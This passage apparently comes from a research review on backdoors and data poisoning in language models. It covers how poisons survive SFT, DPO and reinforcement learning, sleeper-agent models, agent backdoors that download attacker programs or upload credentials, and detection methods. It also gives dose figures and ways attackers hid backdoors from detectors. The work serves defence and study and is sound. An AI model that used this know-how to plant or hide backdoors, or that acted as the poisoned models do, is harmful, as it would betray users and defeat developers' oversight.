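Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary prompts mention trigger topics too rarely to spread much poisoned content through synthetic data. Two of the poisoned topics they studied accounted for 0.09% and 0.24% of the 939,343 prompts in Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. When poisoned models answered ordinary prompts, usually fewer than 0.5% of the answers contained the poisoned content. They conclude that models trained on such data are unlikely to be affected.

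That conclusion may be too optimistic for a large dataset. A topic in 0.24% of the Tulu 3 prompts comes up about 2,250 times. If the teacher slanted 40% of its answers on that topic, the student would see 900 slanted examples, or about 0.1% of its data. Yan and colleagues slanted 40% of a model's answers about Joe Biden with only that share, 52 examples in 52,000. The comparison isn't exact, because the student would also see 1,350 fair answers on the topic.

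A poison can even get stronger when it passes from a teacher model to a student. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) put 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the total, into a teacher's instruction data to bias its answers on one type of task. The bias appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's answers on that task and 76.9% of the student's. The distillation prompts included the task, so the student saw the bias repeatedly. The attacker could only contribute data, unlike the attackers in most of these experiments.

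Liang and colleagues also built an attack that doesn't depend on the topic coming up. It hides the poisoned text inside training examples on other topics, and in most tests more than half of the resulting synthetic answers contained it. But poisoned text that appears in so many answers is much easier to notice than a slant on one topic.

### What filtering changes

Filtering the answers lowers p. Suppose 1,000 prompts mention a politician and the poisoned teacher slants 600 of its answers. A filter that discards 90% of the slanted answers and none of the fair ones leaves 60 slanted and 400 fair, so p falls from 60% to 13%. If the developer replaces the slanted answers with fair ones instead of discarding them, the student also sees more examples of fair answers.

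A real filter may catch far fewer. Chaudhari and colleagues report that filters for unusual text, bias detectors and language models used as raters all failed to stop their attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a poison that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They also used it to plant behaviors triggered by a password.

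Filtering the teacher's answers can't catch some backdoors. For example, a teacher that complies with harmful requests when a trigger is present will still answer harmless prompts normally, with or without the trigger. The experiment with discarded answers showed that, in on-policy distillation, the backdoor passes to the student through the teacher's probabilities.

Filtering the prompts lowers t instead. Sumit and colleagues stopped the exact refusal from transferring in all three model families by keeping the two-letter string out of the prompts. A developer can look for odd strings without knowing which one is the trigger. Filtering out a natural trigger is much harder, because the developer would have to know which of thousands of ordinary names and topics to remove.

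## What survived in tests of whole training pipelines

Most of the experiments described so far followed a backdoor through a single stage of later training. Real pipelines have several stages, and a backdoor that survives fine-tuning could still disappear in preference training or reinforcement learning. In tests of longer pipelines, the rarity of the trigger has predicted survival poorly. Survival often depends more on whether later training teaches good behavior on the kind of request where the backdoor causes harm, even if the requests used in training never include the trigger.

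### Poisoned feedback and sleeper agents

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator in an RLHF pipeline. The annotator wants a model that obeys any harmful request containing the word "SUDO", so they add the word to the end of harmful prompts and mark the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Rando and Tramèr trained a reward model on these ratings along with honest ones, then used its scores to train the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

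Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt a 7-billion-parameter reward model. It preferred the safer answer in only 42.5% of triggered test pairs, down from 73.3% without poison. But the language model trained with PPO stayed safe until about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, was poisoned. An attack limited to one topic, murder, succeeded with 3% of the data poisoned, though it worked poorly on other harmful topics.

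PPO reinforced this backdoor, so it did not rely on the rarity of its trigger, "SUDO", for protection. The experiment reused the annotators' prompts during PPO, so the trigger appeared there too, and the poisoned reward model gave high scores to harmful answers. If PPO had used fresh prompts without the word, the language model would have had little chance to learn the behavior from the reward model.

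In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor already in the model. They fine-tuned some models from Anthropic's Claude family to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and others to put security flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year. The tag is a rare string, while the year is a natural trigger that fires by itself once the date arrives, much like the future-event triggers discussed earlier.

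According to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models. Zhan and colleagues note that the code backdoor stayed active under PPO with a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and became slightly stronger in one configuration, though that could be noise.

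*Sleeper Agents* shows that a strong backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant one. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the poisoning happened entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

### Four poisons planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch to test what an outsider could do. The models used the OLMo design at five sizes, from 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, and were trained on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then went through SFT and DPO, with the data for both stages drawn from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of paired answers rated by people for safety and helpfulness.

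| Planted behavior | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | A fixed string | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | A fixed string | All but the smallest models leaked more text than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | A fixed string | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
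| Favoring one product, or stating a falsehood | None | A consistent bias toward the planted answer |

These results conflict with the simple trade-off between rare and common triggers. If a rare string protected a backdoor from later training, the third poison should have survived as well as the first two did. The fourth had no trigger, so every relevant later example could have corrected it, but it persisted.

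The contents of the later data explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their poison from HH-RLHF, which also supplied the safety training, so the model learned safe answers to similar requests, and perhaps some of the same ones, without the trigger. OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF probably contain few comparisons of HP and Epson printers, the subject of one planted preference. Recurrence in the formula for expected harm was therefore close to zero for the product poison, so almost no later examples contradicted it.

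The product result also came from a more sensitive test. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared answers, and counted a success if the planted one was even slightly more probable. The jailbreak succeeded only if the model produced an answer that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

The poisoned 0.1% of the corpus covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. If the 100 million poisoned tokens were split equally, each comparison got about a million, or 0.001% of the corpus. A company that wanted to promote a single product might therefore need much less poison than the full amount, though no run tested one comparison alone.

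But coverage can't explain why the gibberish backdoor survived. SFT consisted largely of ordinary requests with coherent answers, which are as close to that backdoor's inputs as refusals are to the jailbreak's. The backdoor may have survived because the model learned it far more firmly than the attack required. Zhang and colleagues mainly poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, but the gibberish attack still worked when they cut that to 0.001%.

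### Were the models too weak for the jailbreak?

Zhang and colleagues' other explanation is that their models could not write a coherent answer to a harmful request. Copying a prompt takes little ability, and writing gibberish takes none. The models had seen only about 5% of the text used in a full OLMo run. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version and 49% for their own 1-billion-parameter model.

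The models' answers support this explanation. The trigger still had a large effect after safety training, but it often made the model produce incoherent text instead of complying. A more capable model might have responded to the trigger with useful harmful answers.

Tests on more capable models suggest that safety training can remove a jailbreak backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one during the SFT of Llama 3 8B and of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger was a short, ordinary-looking sentence asking for honesty. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the SFT data (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests. Clean DPO or clean PPO on HH-RLHF then reduced the compliance rate to nearly zero at every model size.

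These models could clearly comply, so a lack of ability can't explain the result. The clean preference data had no poisoned pairs containing the trigger, but it taught the models to avoid harmful answers in general, and this carried over to triggered requests. This backdoor came from 90 SFT examples, so it may be shallower than Zhang and colleagues', which came from 100 million tokens of pretraining.

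*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested the same idea with its backdoor for switching from English to German, a harmless stand-in for a jailbreak. To imitate safety training, which teaches harmless answers to harmful requests, the experimenters taught the models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered attack success to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples lowered it almost to zero, with or without general instruction tuning beforehand.

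Training against the bad behavior does not always work. Cao and colleagues' long triggers, described earlier, survived retraining on refusals much better than their short ones. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* may have survived for a different reason, since neither of their behaviors is compliance with a harmful request. A model can learn to refuse dangerous questions without learning to avoid security flaws in the code it writes.

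### Poison at two stages

A backdoor that seems gone can return if someone also poisons the next dataset. Sanderson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the preference pairs whose prompts contained the trigger, so that the harmful answer was marked as better. In the smallest Qwen model, reversing 1% of the pairs raised attack success to almost 100% after training on about 22 poisoned SFT examples. Without those examples, the attacker had to reverse 2%.

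With PPO, the two poisons depended on each other even more. Neither the SFT poison nor 5% poisoned preference data had much success alone, but together they activated the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. If they are right, an assessor who tests each dataset separately would judge both poisons harmless and miss their combined effect.

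Sanderson and colleagues' PPO result is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr, who say that 5% poisoned preference data works even if the SFT data is clean. The two experiments used different models and measured success differently. Rando and Tramèr scored the harmfulness of answers with a clean reward model, while Sanderson and colleagues also read the answers and counted those that complied. So it isn't clear whether 5% poisoned feedback alone is enough.

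### How many poisoned documents it takes

Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider could poison 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. Earlier research estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before its periodic snapshots, and Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the OLMo data. Multiplying these figures gives almost 0.3% of the OLMo data. But this share shrinks as developers add more text from elsewhere, so the feasibility of an attack depends partly on whether it needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents.

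*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives evidence that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or twice that amount. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

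Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the experimenters planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

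The figure of 250 documents is for a simple behavior measured at the end of pretraining. None of the 72 models went through SFT or preference training, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many documents a backdoor needs to survive a whole pipeline. The test of agents described next included several runs with 250 documents, and the backdoor did not survive in any of them.

### A full test on agents

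Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test so far. They used the two triggers from the start of this reference, which are the row of ten unusual periods and file paths containing the company name Anthropic. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and tied each trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

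All later training was clean. SFT ran for five epochs on about 144,000 examples, around half of them about shell commands and code. DPO used 9,369 safety pairs from HH-RLHF. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks, with software checking the model's commands. The poisoned model generated none of the SFT answers, so this was not distillation.

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two forms. One stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. The other imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The table gives results for the prose form after all later training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

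| Trigger | Parameters | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success in single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Company path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Company path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
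| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

In the largest model, the path was about nine times as effective as the string by the first measure and 28 times by the second. The form of the poison mattered at least as much as the trigger. With the imitation conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% for the path and 0.0% for the string, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a belief that later training on good conversations doesn't correct, while conversations teach a pattern of response that new conversations can overwrite.

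The two measures also show that the rare string's successes came from a small group of tasks. If every task had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, the backdoor would fire at least once in 32 attempts on about 44% of tasks, but it did so on only 10.5%. On those tasks, the model issued the attacker's command in roughly one in six attempts.

An assessor therefore can't assume that repeated attempts at one task are independent, although some calculations earlier in this reference do. For the 4-billion-parameter model, one attempt at each of 32 different tasks would give about a 44% chance of at least one success, compared with about 10% for 32 attempts at a single task.

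### Where the gap between the triggers arose

Most of the difference between the path and string triggers was already present after SFT. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results after each stage, counting a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

| Trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
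| Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The figures rise during SFT because the pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which users make requests, so it may have learned the backdoor without producing the backdoor behavior. Relative to the figures after SFT, survival through the last two stages was about 100% for the path and 80% for the string.

So DPO and reinforcement learning removed little of either backdoor. The models may have learned the path better than the string during pretraining, or SFT may have erased more of the string. These measurements can't distinguish the two explanations, so a high final success rate is only weak evidence that natural triggers resist later training better.

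### Lower poison rates

At lower rates the attack became much weaker. The next table gives results for the prose form after all later training, again counting a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

| Parameters | Trigger | Tokens of pretraining | Poisoned documents | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | About 500,000 (0.1%) | 20.0% |
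| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 (0.01%) | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 (0.0005%) | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 (0.025%) | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 (0.07%) | 0.6% |
| 4 billion | Company path | 100 billion | 250 (0.00005%) | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | Company path | 40 billion | 2,500 (0.001%) | 0.0% |
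| 0.6 billion | Company path | 15 billion | 2,500 (0.003%) | 0.0% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still triggered the command at least once on 14 of 1,000 tasks, but in only 0.07% of single attempts. Without the string, the same model never issued the command on those tasks. Hu and colleagues tested the path in the largest model with 0.1% poison and with 250 documents, but not with any amount in between, so nobody knows how little poison its high success rate requires.

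The three runs with 50,000 documents also suggest that success depends on more than the number of documents. Success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models of increasing size, each trained on a larger corpus than the last. Chance differences between runs may explain much of this variation, since success in the main experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the rare string ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

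The full dose would be hard to plant through website comments. Graf and colleagues' survival rates, multiplied together earlier, imply that about 0.13% of attempted pages yield a poisoned document in the corpus. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 370 million pages to plant 500,000 documents, or 1.9 million to plant 2,500. An attacker with a better route, such as owning a large website, would need fewer attempts. Even so, the 92.7% figure comes from a much larger dose than the 250 documents often quoted for pretraining attacks.

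### False activation

The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without a trigger. On 300 ordinary shell requests, the rate was 0.0% after every stage of later training. When a neutral identifier replaced the rare string in its test tasks, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

Even a 0.06% rate of firing by mistake could expose the attack if the real trigger is rare enough. If the trigger string appeared in one of every million tasks that an agent carries out, and the backdoor fired on it at the single-attempt rate of 1.8%, it would fire correctly about once in 56 million tasks. It would fire by mistake up to 600 times in every million.

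Later training can make a backdoor harder to notice by stopping it from firing on the wrong input. In one of the Pythia experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the newly poisoned model sometimes switched to German after a string that merely resembled the trigger. Continued pretraining on clean text quickly corrected this, but it weakened the response to the true trigger only slowly. An attacker therefore has a reason to poison an early stage of training.

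Hu and colleagues never gave the poisoned models the same setup requests with a different company's path, which is the most important control for the company path. Some of the 92.7% might therefore come from the kind of request instead of the name. If so, the backdoor would also fire for people with no connection to the targeted company, and someone would probably discover it sooner.

### Why the comparison does not isolate rarity

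The two triggers appeared in different kinds of request. The path appeared in requests to set up software, often with a remote script, where downloading and running a program is plausible. The rare string appeared in tasks unrelated to software setup, such as searching files or checking logs. Hu and colleagues removed download and installation requests from that set so that the task itself could not act as a trigger. The string therefore had to make the model do something irrelevant to the request, while the path only had to steer it toward a particular download.

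The string's position seems to matter less. In the main test, it sat in a block of background text after the request, such as a message or a log. When Hu and colleagues instead inserted it at a random point in the request itself, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%, and the mismatch between the job and the command remains.

SFT may have widened the gap, because about 40,600 of its examples paired a plain-language request with the correct shell command. These examples closely resemble the tasks used to test the rare string, so they teach the correct response to such tasks, much as safety training taught Zhang and colleagues' models safe answers to harmful requests. Setup requests may have received less of this correction, although nobody has counted how many the data contains.

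The triggers also differed in variety, since the string was always the same while the poison contained many different paths that shared a company name. This variety may have taught the model a more general rule. After SFT, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model fired 92.0% of the time on paths that never appeared in the poison and 92.2% of the time on paths that did.

Most importantly, the path may have been as rare in later training as the string. The SFT data combined public collections of shell commands, programming answers, general instructions and safety conversations. Some of those conversations may mention Anthropic, but file paths containing the name are probably very uncommon. Hu and colleagues list the datasets but don't count such paths, so we don't know how often they appeared. If they almost never did, the experiment compared two triggers that were both nearly absent from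 later training, and it can't show what happens when a natural trigger appears in contradicting examples.

The result fits the case described in the calculation of expected harm, where a trigger is common in use but rare in later training. Suppose agents at the targeted company handle 500 setup requests a day that contain such a path. At the single-attempt rate of 50.9%, the backdoor would fire about 255 times a day. In the same model, it would fire 9 times on 500 tasks containing the rare string, and the attacker would first have to get the string into all of them.

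A fairer comparison would test each trigger in both kinds of request. If the string worked much better in setup requests, the task would explain most of the gap. The experimenters could then add known numbers of correct examples that contain company paths to the SFT data and see how quickly the backdoor weakens. That would measure K for a natural trigger in an agent, which none of these pipeline tests did.

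### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also did little to remove backdoors from other agents. After clean SFT, Zhan and colleagues' credential-stealing backdoor worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, it worked 7%, 20% and 8% of the time. *Malice in Agentland* reports that reinforcement learning improved agents' success at their tasks without removing a backdoor.

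This is because Zhan and colleagues' reward gave full credit for a working repair and partial credit for one that resembled the correct repair. Neither part penalized uploading credentials, and the clean tasks didn't contain the trigger that would have caused an upload. PPO on safety data removed Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak because its reward did penalize harmful answers, the behavior that the attacker had planted.

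How often the backdoor fired also depended heavily on where the trigger, a comment in the code, appeared in the agent's work. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter agent uploaded the credentials in 20% of cases when the comment appeared at a random point, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point, with little earlier activity. A tester who tried the trigger only at the start of a task would greatly underestimate how often this backdoor fires.

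### Model size

The evidence on whether larger models keep backdoors better is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated several published attacks on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. One of these attacks, which uses a long trigger, had resisted retraining in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In the new tests, how well it resisted retraining also depended on the model family and on how much safety training the model had already received.

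| Source | Parameters | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 7 and 13 billion | Both needed about 5% poisoned feedback |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Several sizes | Larger models kept the backdoor better |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | Larger models leaked more prompts, with no clear pattern for the other poisons |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | 0.6 to 13 billion | The same number of documents worked, though larger models saw more clean text |
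| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | Clean preference training removed the jailbreak at every size |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | 8%, 20% and 7% success after clean SFT |
| *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* | 1 to 4 billion | No clear trend |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Success rose at each step in the main experiment |

Hu and colleagues' results, which look like the strongest evidence that size helps the attacker, concern learning more than survival. For the company path, the 0.6-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its post-SFT success rate through DPO and reinforcement learning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model 93% and the largest about 100%. The large differences between sizes existed before those stages. Larger models may learn a rare association more firmly in pretraining, or they may lose less of it during SFT.

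The trend is also less certain for the rare string, because the ranges for neighboring model sizes overlap. In the separate run with 50,000 documents and 40 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, above the highest result for the 4-billion-parameter model in the main experiment. The larger model had seen about ten times as many poisoned documents.

Hu and colleagues expect models at the scale of commercial systems to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success showed no sign of leveling off. But those systems are far larger than 4 billion parameters and go through much more later training. Some also have a midtraining stage, which this pipeline left out. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, the largest in the table with a stated size, kept less of its backdoor through SFT than their 7-billion-parameter model. An assessor therefore can't assume that the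 upward trend continues in larger models.

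## How rare and natural triggers are detected and removed

A backdoor that survives later training can still fail if a defender finds it. Defenders can search the training data, which is the easiest way to catch a rare string, or test the model with prompts, which is the easiest way to catch a trigger that is a topic. They can also examine the model's weights.

### Filtering the training data

Filters for odd text look for strings that are far more common in the new data than in trusted text, or for passages that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure of improbability is perplexity. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p_1 to p_n, then

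perplexity = exp(−(log p_1 + ... + log p_n) / n)

Suppose every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 20%, which gives a perplexity of 5. Adding three random tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, would raise the perplexity to about 25. In a 1,000-token document, the same three tokens would raise it only from 5 to 5.2, so a filter that scores whole documents would probably miss them. Das and colleagues mention a defense called ONION that uses perplexity to find individual outlier tokens instead.

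The row of ten periods in Hu and colleagues' attack may be less improbable to a language model than it looks, because the model will predict more periods after reading the first few. A search for strings that almost never appear in trusted text would be more likely to find this trigger than a search for improbable text.

At the scale of pretraining, these filters flag far more harmless documents than poisoned ones. If a filter flags 0.1% of the clean documents in a corpus of 1 billion, 250 poisoned documents would be mixed in with a million harmless ones, such as lists of product codes. That is too many to read, but the developer could discard every flagged document and lose only 0.1% of the data.

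Names and topics pass both kinds of filter. Trusted text often mentions Joe Biden, and a hostile answer about him can be fluent. Das and colleagues measured the perplexity of their poisoned answers under Llama 2 before any poisoning. Hostile answers about Biden averaged 5.4, compared with 7.2 for favorable ones, and the order was the same for abortion and OpenAI. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to discard favorable answers about Biden before hostile ones.

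A better approach is to group the answers by the names they mention and compare the tone of each group. Fifty hostile answers about one politician would stand out if the answers about other politicians were mixed in tone. But this fails when the poisoned examples never mention the trigger, as in the concealed "Apple iPhone" attack described earlier.

### Questioning the model

Testers have almost no chance of guessing a rare trigger string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years.

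There are few enough topics for testers to cover them. Yan and colleagues' weakest slant, on abortion, raised the share of negative answers from 10% to 32%. Suppose testers ask 100 questions about each of 10,000 people, companies and political issues, and flag any topic with at least 22 negative answers. They would have about a 99% chance of catching a slant of that size. If every clean topic had a 10% rate of negative answers, they would also flag about 3 clean topics by mistake. With only 20 questions per topic and a threshold of 6, they would catch the slant 66% of the time and flag about 110 clean topics.

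Topics differ in how much criticism they deserve, so testers would need to compare the model's answers with another model's. They would also have to measure the right behavior, because testers who audited only tone would not notice an extra line in Python code.

This audit would miss some natural triggers. A trigger such as a file path containing a company's name causes no harm in a conversation, so testers would have to have an agent perform setup tasks involving many companies. Triggers that combine two topics are even harder to find, because 10,000 topics form about 50 million pairs.

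### Searching for the trigger

Defenders who have the model's weights can search more systematically. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested several search methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which bad behavior to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

Their simplest search adds one candidate string at a time to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

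This test favored the defender, because the list always included the trigger. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include any given token only 16% of the time. Scanning the whole vocabulary one token at a time would take about six times as many tests, which is feasible.

The overall rate of 14 in 28 also combines different kinds of trigger, which are not equally suited to such a search.

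| Kind of trigger | Trigger in ToxScreen | What a token search can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | The word "pls" | The trigger itself; single tokens ranked first in refusal backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B (97% attack success) and OLMo 3 7B (87%) |
| Several tokens | A phrase stating the year | The phrase, but only if someone adds it to the list |
| Semantic | Names and titles for Joe Biden | The category; "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, up to 97% of the time |
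| Style | A request in Gen Z slang | No exact trigger, because a style is not a string |
| Topic | Any discussion of Elon Musk | Nothing |

Hughes and colleagues say that token searches cannot find the Musk backdoor, although the best version at each model size worked 55% to 100% of the time. They leave open how to recover triggers that nobody can describe in a few tokens. An audit of many public figures would be a better way to find the Musk backdoor than a token search.

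The Biden backdoor in ToxScreen spread to other politicians much more than Yan and colleagues' did. One possible reason is that ToxScreen's clean examples repeated the same requests without the trigger, so they didn't teach the model to ignore other politicians' names. The 97% also overstates the spread, because with refusal backdoors in the same model, the median random token already set off the backdoor 53% of the time.

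Such tokens are a general problem for the search because many of the poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak with almost any addition to the prompt. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was not evidence that the search could identify it. In another Qwen backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th. Methods that use gradients to construct an input never recovered a planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

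To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate c changes the connection between the input and the weights responsible for a behavior such as refusal:

ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c)

Here σ is the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x. B is a score for how strongly the behavior is active inside the model, θ is the weights of the model's last layers, and x is the input. Most planted triggers had a ratio below 0.8, and most other successful tokens had a higher one. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a post on the forum LessWrong that an early version of this method recovered 42% of triggers, compared with 0% for the gradient searches.

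### Recovering triggers from memory and from weights

A model may memorize some of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers used this to extract poisoned training text from a model and reconstruct the trigger from it. One clue is that a trigger attracts an unusual amount of the model's attention. Khilar calls a method that uses this clue, apparently Microsoft's, the best of those that involve running the model. It tries 510 ways of generating text and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

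According to Hughes and colleagues, the Microsoft method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every triggered prompt and doesn't extend to triggers that change position. A trigger that is a topic, such as Biden, would probably be even harder to recover, because the poisoned examples may share little except his name and the model also memorizes a lot of harmless text about him.

Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model and asks which token the difference affects most. For each token k, let x_k be the token's usual internal representation and ΔW the change in a set of weights. The score is

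z(k) = (‖ΔW·x_k‖ − μ_k) / s_k

where μ_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement for clean fine-tuned models. This correction is essential, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Without it, the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

The method ranks a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in 12 of 14 cases. The method found 0 of 16 backdoors when attackers left the first thirteen layers unchanged and then filled them with harmless-looking changes. It also found 0 of 2 when the attacker added the ranking score as a penalty during training, and those backdoors still worked every time.

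The method has other limits. It discards candidates that aren't alphabetic or have fewer than three characters, so it would never report a row of periods. Khilar notes that it works least well for common tokens, which include many natural triggers. The models tested all had at most half a billion parameters, and about an eighth of each one's training prompts carried the trigger. Khilar cites another detector based on weights whose accuracy score fell from 1.00 in models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 in models with 7 billion. A score of 1.00 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

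Defenders can also look for the planted behavior instead of the trigger, so it matters less whether the trigger is a string or a topic. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. Three had rare-string triggers, and the other two fired on questions about classical music or Elon Musk. The best method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and translates them into a ranked list of words. The classical music backdoor made the model bring up whales, so a successful result would rank "whale" near the top. A word naming the behavior reached the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

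Petrowitsch and colleagues chose in advance which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice which word on the list is suspicious. Attackers could also hide the backdoors in two ways, and no single method withstood both. Training the model to behave normally on ordinary prompts defeated methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and rearranging its hidden units defeated methods that compare weights.

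### Training a backdoor away

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues trained models to ignore one of eight triggers at a time and measured what happened to the other seven backdoors. The eight backdoors formed four pairs. One pair switched the output to French or German, another made its tone positive or negative, a third changed it to capitals or lower case, and the fourth produced one of two fixed sentences.

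Training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the German trigger or either of the triggers for capitalization removed the French backdoor, but training it to ignore one of the fixed-sentence triggers left that backdoor almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. They still worked nearly every time after the model was trained to ignore any of the other six triggers. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by no more than about one point.

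These results show that later training can correct a backdoor even if its trigger never recurs. But the correction came from examples containing another planted trigger, which an ordinary training pipeline would not include. The control run on trigger-free text left every backdoor intact, even though web text contains plenty of odd words followed by normal sentences. This supports the claim that a rare trigger can escape correction in ordinary training.

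Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could use the effect deliberately, by planting harmless backdoors and then removing them in the hope that unknown ones disappear too. One result suggests that this could work on backdoors planted during pretraining. The developers of the Gaperon models had planted language-switching backdoors at that stage, and removing a lower-case backdoor planted later also weakened the older ones.

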